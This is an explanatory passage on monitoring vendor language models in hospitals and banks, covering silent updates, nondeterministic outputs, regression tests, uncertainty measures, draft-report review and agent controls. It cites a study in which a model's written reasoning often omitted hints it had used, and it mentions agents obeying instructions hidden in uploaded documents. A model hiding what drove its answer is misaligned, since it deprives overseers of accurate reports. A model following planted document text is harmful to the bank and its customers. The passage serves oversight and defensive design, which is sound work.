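A hospital that uses a vendor's language model over the internet may not know when the model changes, as it would if it trained the model itself. The vendor can replace the model, and the device maker can alter the prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request) or the guardrails that filter answers. Many systems also retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, so replacing a treatment guideline in the library changes the answers even if the model stays the same. Such changes are often the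 purpose of retrieval, but they still need testing.

The best-known early measurement is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version wrapped the code in formatting marks. A change like this can break a customer's product without making the model less capable. A programmer could easily delete the marks, but an automated system that ran the code as delivered would have failed on most requests.

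A change to one component can also fail to trigger any existing alarm. Aldridge and Krawciw's hypothetical hedge fund trades on embeddings, lists of numbers that a vendor's model uses to represent the meaning of news stories. If the vendor upgrades the model, the same story gets different numbers, and the fund's trading rule, trained on the old ones, may treat good news as neutral. The data feed, the embedding model and the trading rule could each pass their own checks, so someone has to test them together.

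### Different answers to the same question

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same prompt.

Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one open model the same request 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them.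 When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that may differ. The team rewrote the calculations so that batch size didn't matter, and all 1,000 answers then matched, though the model ran more slowly.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested the consistency of five models on three kinds of financial task, using 480 runs. At temperature zero, two small models gave fully consistent outputs, but the largest was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. Database queries stayed stable even at a slightly higher temperature, while answers based on retrieved documents varied more. Five models and 16 runs per condition are too few to show that size causes inconsistency. The study also doesn't equate consistency with accuracy, since a model that reported the same wrong profit figure every time would score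 100% for consistency.

The two researchers call this output drift, but it is present from the first day, so it isn't drift in the sense used here. It does make drift harder to detect. Rerunning old cases shows whether someone has changed a frozen classifier, but a generative model may give different outputs even when no one has changed it.

### Version pinning and regression tests

Version pinning sends all of a customer's requests to one dated version of the vendor's model. This prevents silent updates, so it is the first thing to ask for in a contract, along with notice of changes. But pinning doesn't freeze prompts or retrieved documents, and vendors eventually retire old versions. The device maker then has to move to a new model by the vendor's deadline. A predetermined change control plan can set out the tests for that move, though the FDA is still asking how manufacturers should detect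 and respond to vendor-initiated updates.

A regression test runs a fixed set of cases with known answers and compares the results with earlier ones. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that device makers run one nightly to catch unannounced changes by a cloud vendor. This is a good idea because the cases are already labelled. The X-ray hospital needed 14 days to collect 69 true cases, but a test set can include that many from the start and reveal the same fall in sensitivity overnight.

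The test has to allow for normal variation between runs. Suppose a test set has 200 cases, including 20 that the model each gets right in half of its runs. Two runs of an unchanged model will differ in accuracy by at least two percentage points about 27% of the time. If the company runs the whole set five times on each occasion and compares the averages, a gap that large will appear less than 1% of the time.

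Fixed test cases also can't reveal changes in patients or equipment. If a new scanner makes lungs look different, the model will keep passing the nightly test because all the test images come from the old scanner. The hospital therefore needs a random audit to detect these changes, as well as the regression test for software changes. It should also keep the test cases private, since a vendor might otherwise train its next model on them, and that model could score well by memorizing them.

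### How sure is a language model?

Three possible measures of a language model's uncertainty are the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and the agreement among several of its answers to the same question.

Token probabilities take little compute to obtain, but they measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. If a model is equally likely to use any of four phrases that all mean "no fracture", each gets 25% and the model looks very unsure, even though its answer would mean the same thing every time. Training also affects these probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions of 0.007 before the further training that turned the model into an assistant, and 0.074 after it. Some vendors don't let customers see token probabilities.

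Users can ask any vendor's model how sure it is. But Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models tended to be overconfident, mostly stating confidence levels between 80% and 100%. For a bank's automatic shut-off, Aldridge and Krawciw prefer signals from inside the model to its stated confidence. That is reasonable only if the bank has checked that those signals still predict errors after the vendor's final stage of training.

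Agreement across sampled answers is closer to what a radiologist wants to know. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures this agreement by having a model answer each question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all say "no fracture" in different words, the entropy is zero. If seven say "no fracture" and three say "fracture", it is 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning.

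A measure with an AUROC of 0.79 is useful for choosing which answers to check first, but it misses many confident errors. A model that has learned something false will repeat it in all ten answers. Ten answers also cost about ten times as much as one. These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so a buyer should measure the current model's calibration on the buyer's own cases, and again after each update.

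A single confidence score for a long output, such as a 20-sentence report, doesn't show which sentence to doubt. The conformal method described earlier needs a fixed list of possible labels, which free text lacks. A company can avoid both problems by having the system fill in a form, with an entry for each finding, and write the prose from the form. It can then test and calibrate each entry like any other classifier's output, but the report leaves out anything the form has no entry for.

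### Reviewing a draft report

Companies are developing generative versions of the X-ray model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) names two, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both draft preliminary findings or report text for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both products Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but isn't permission to sell.

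Such a tool changes the radiologist's task. Suppose it writes 1,000 drafts a day, each containing 20 statements, and each statement has a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, about 180 of the drafts will contain at least one. To find the errors, radiologists would have to check all 20,000 statements, about 200 of which would be wrong. Many of the errors would be harmless, such as a misdescribed old scar, but radiologists can't know that without checking.

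Omissions are even harder to catch than wrong statements, because a draft that leaves out a tumour can still read well and contains no wrong sentence for the radiologist to notice. The Purolea quality unit faced the same problem with its missing validation. A radiologist can guard against this by looking at the image and noting the main findings before opening the draft, as the German screening programme required before showing its safety-net alerts. This keeps the check independent but uses some of the time the draft was supposed to save, so a hospital can't count on both the full time saving and a fully independent check.

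### Approval points, limits and logs for agents

An agent's errors can build on one another. Suppose a bank's agent handles 500 loan applications a day, each in ten steps that include gathering documents, extracting the applicant's income, checking employment, running the credit model and drafting a letter. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about 90 applications a day contain a mistake. Some of these mistakes will correct themselves or make no difference. But if the agent misreads a salary at the second step, every later step will be consistent with the wrong figure, and the person who reads the letter will notice nothing odd.

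An approval point makes the agent wait for a person before it continues. The bank could require a 30-second approval at each of the ten steps or a single five-minute approval per application. Either option takes about 42 hours of staff time a day. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 5,000 times is unlikely to be paying attention by the end, so the single longer check is usually better, provided it comes before the decision takes effect and shows the payslip next to the extracted figure. The draft competencies in the FDA's paper similarly place human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

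Action limits restrict what the agent can do. The bank might let it waive fees of up to $50, no more than 100 times a day, so it could waive at most $5,000 before someone checked the day's totals. The limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and it keeps working after the vendor updates the model, when a reviewer's knowledge of the model's usual mistakes may be out of date. Separate software has to enforce the limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt if it reads conflicting text while working, such as a sentence hidden in an uploaded document.

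But limiting which actions an agent can take doesn't ensure that it chooses the right one. An agent allowed to refuse mortgages can refuse an application it should approve. The bank can reduce the harm from mistakes by letting the agent approve clear cases and pass every refusal to a loan officer, though the officer needs enough time and information to disagree.

The same request may not produce the same result twice, so the bank can't reconstruct a decision by running the agent again. The log therefore has to include the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the result of each step. Investigators can then find the misread salary and search for others like it. The agent's own written explanation is less dependable than the log. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers put hints to the answer into questions.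 When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average.

Nobody can read complete logs for 500 applications a day, and the FDA asks whether "supervisory agents" could take over some of the monitoring. Suppose a second model catches 80% of the errors it is able to recognise. It would cut the 90 faulty applications to 18 if it could recognise every error, but only to 54 if it shared half of the first agent's blind spots, perhaps because both use the same foundation model. A bank can find out which case is closer by planting known errors, as it would to test a human reviewer, and should repeat the test whenever either model changes.
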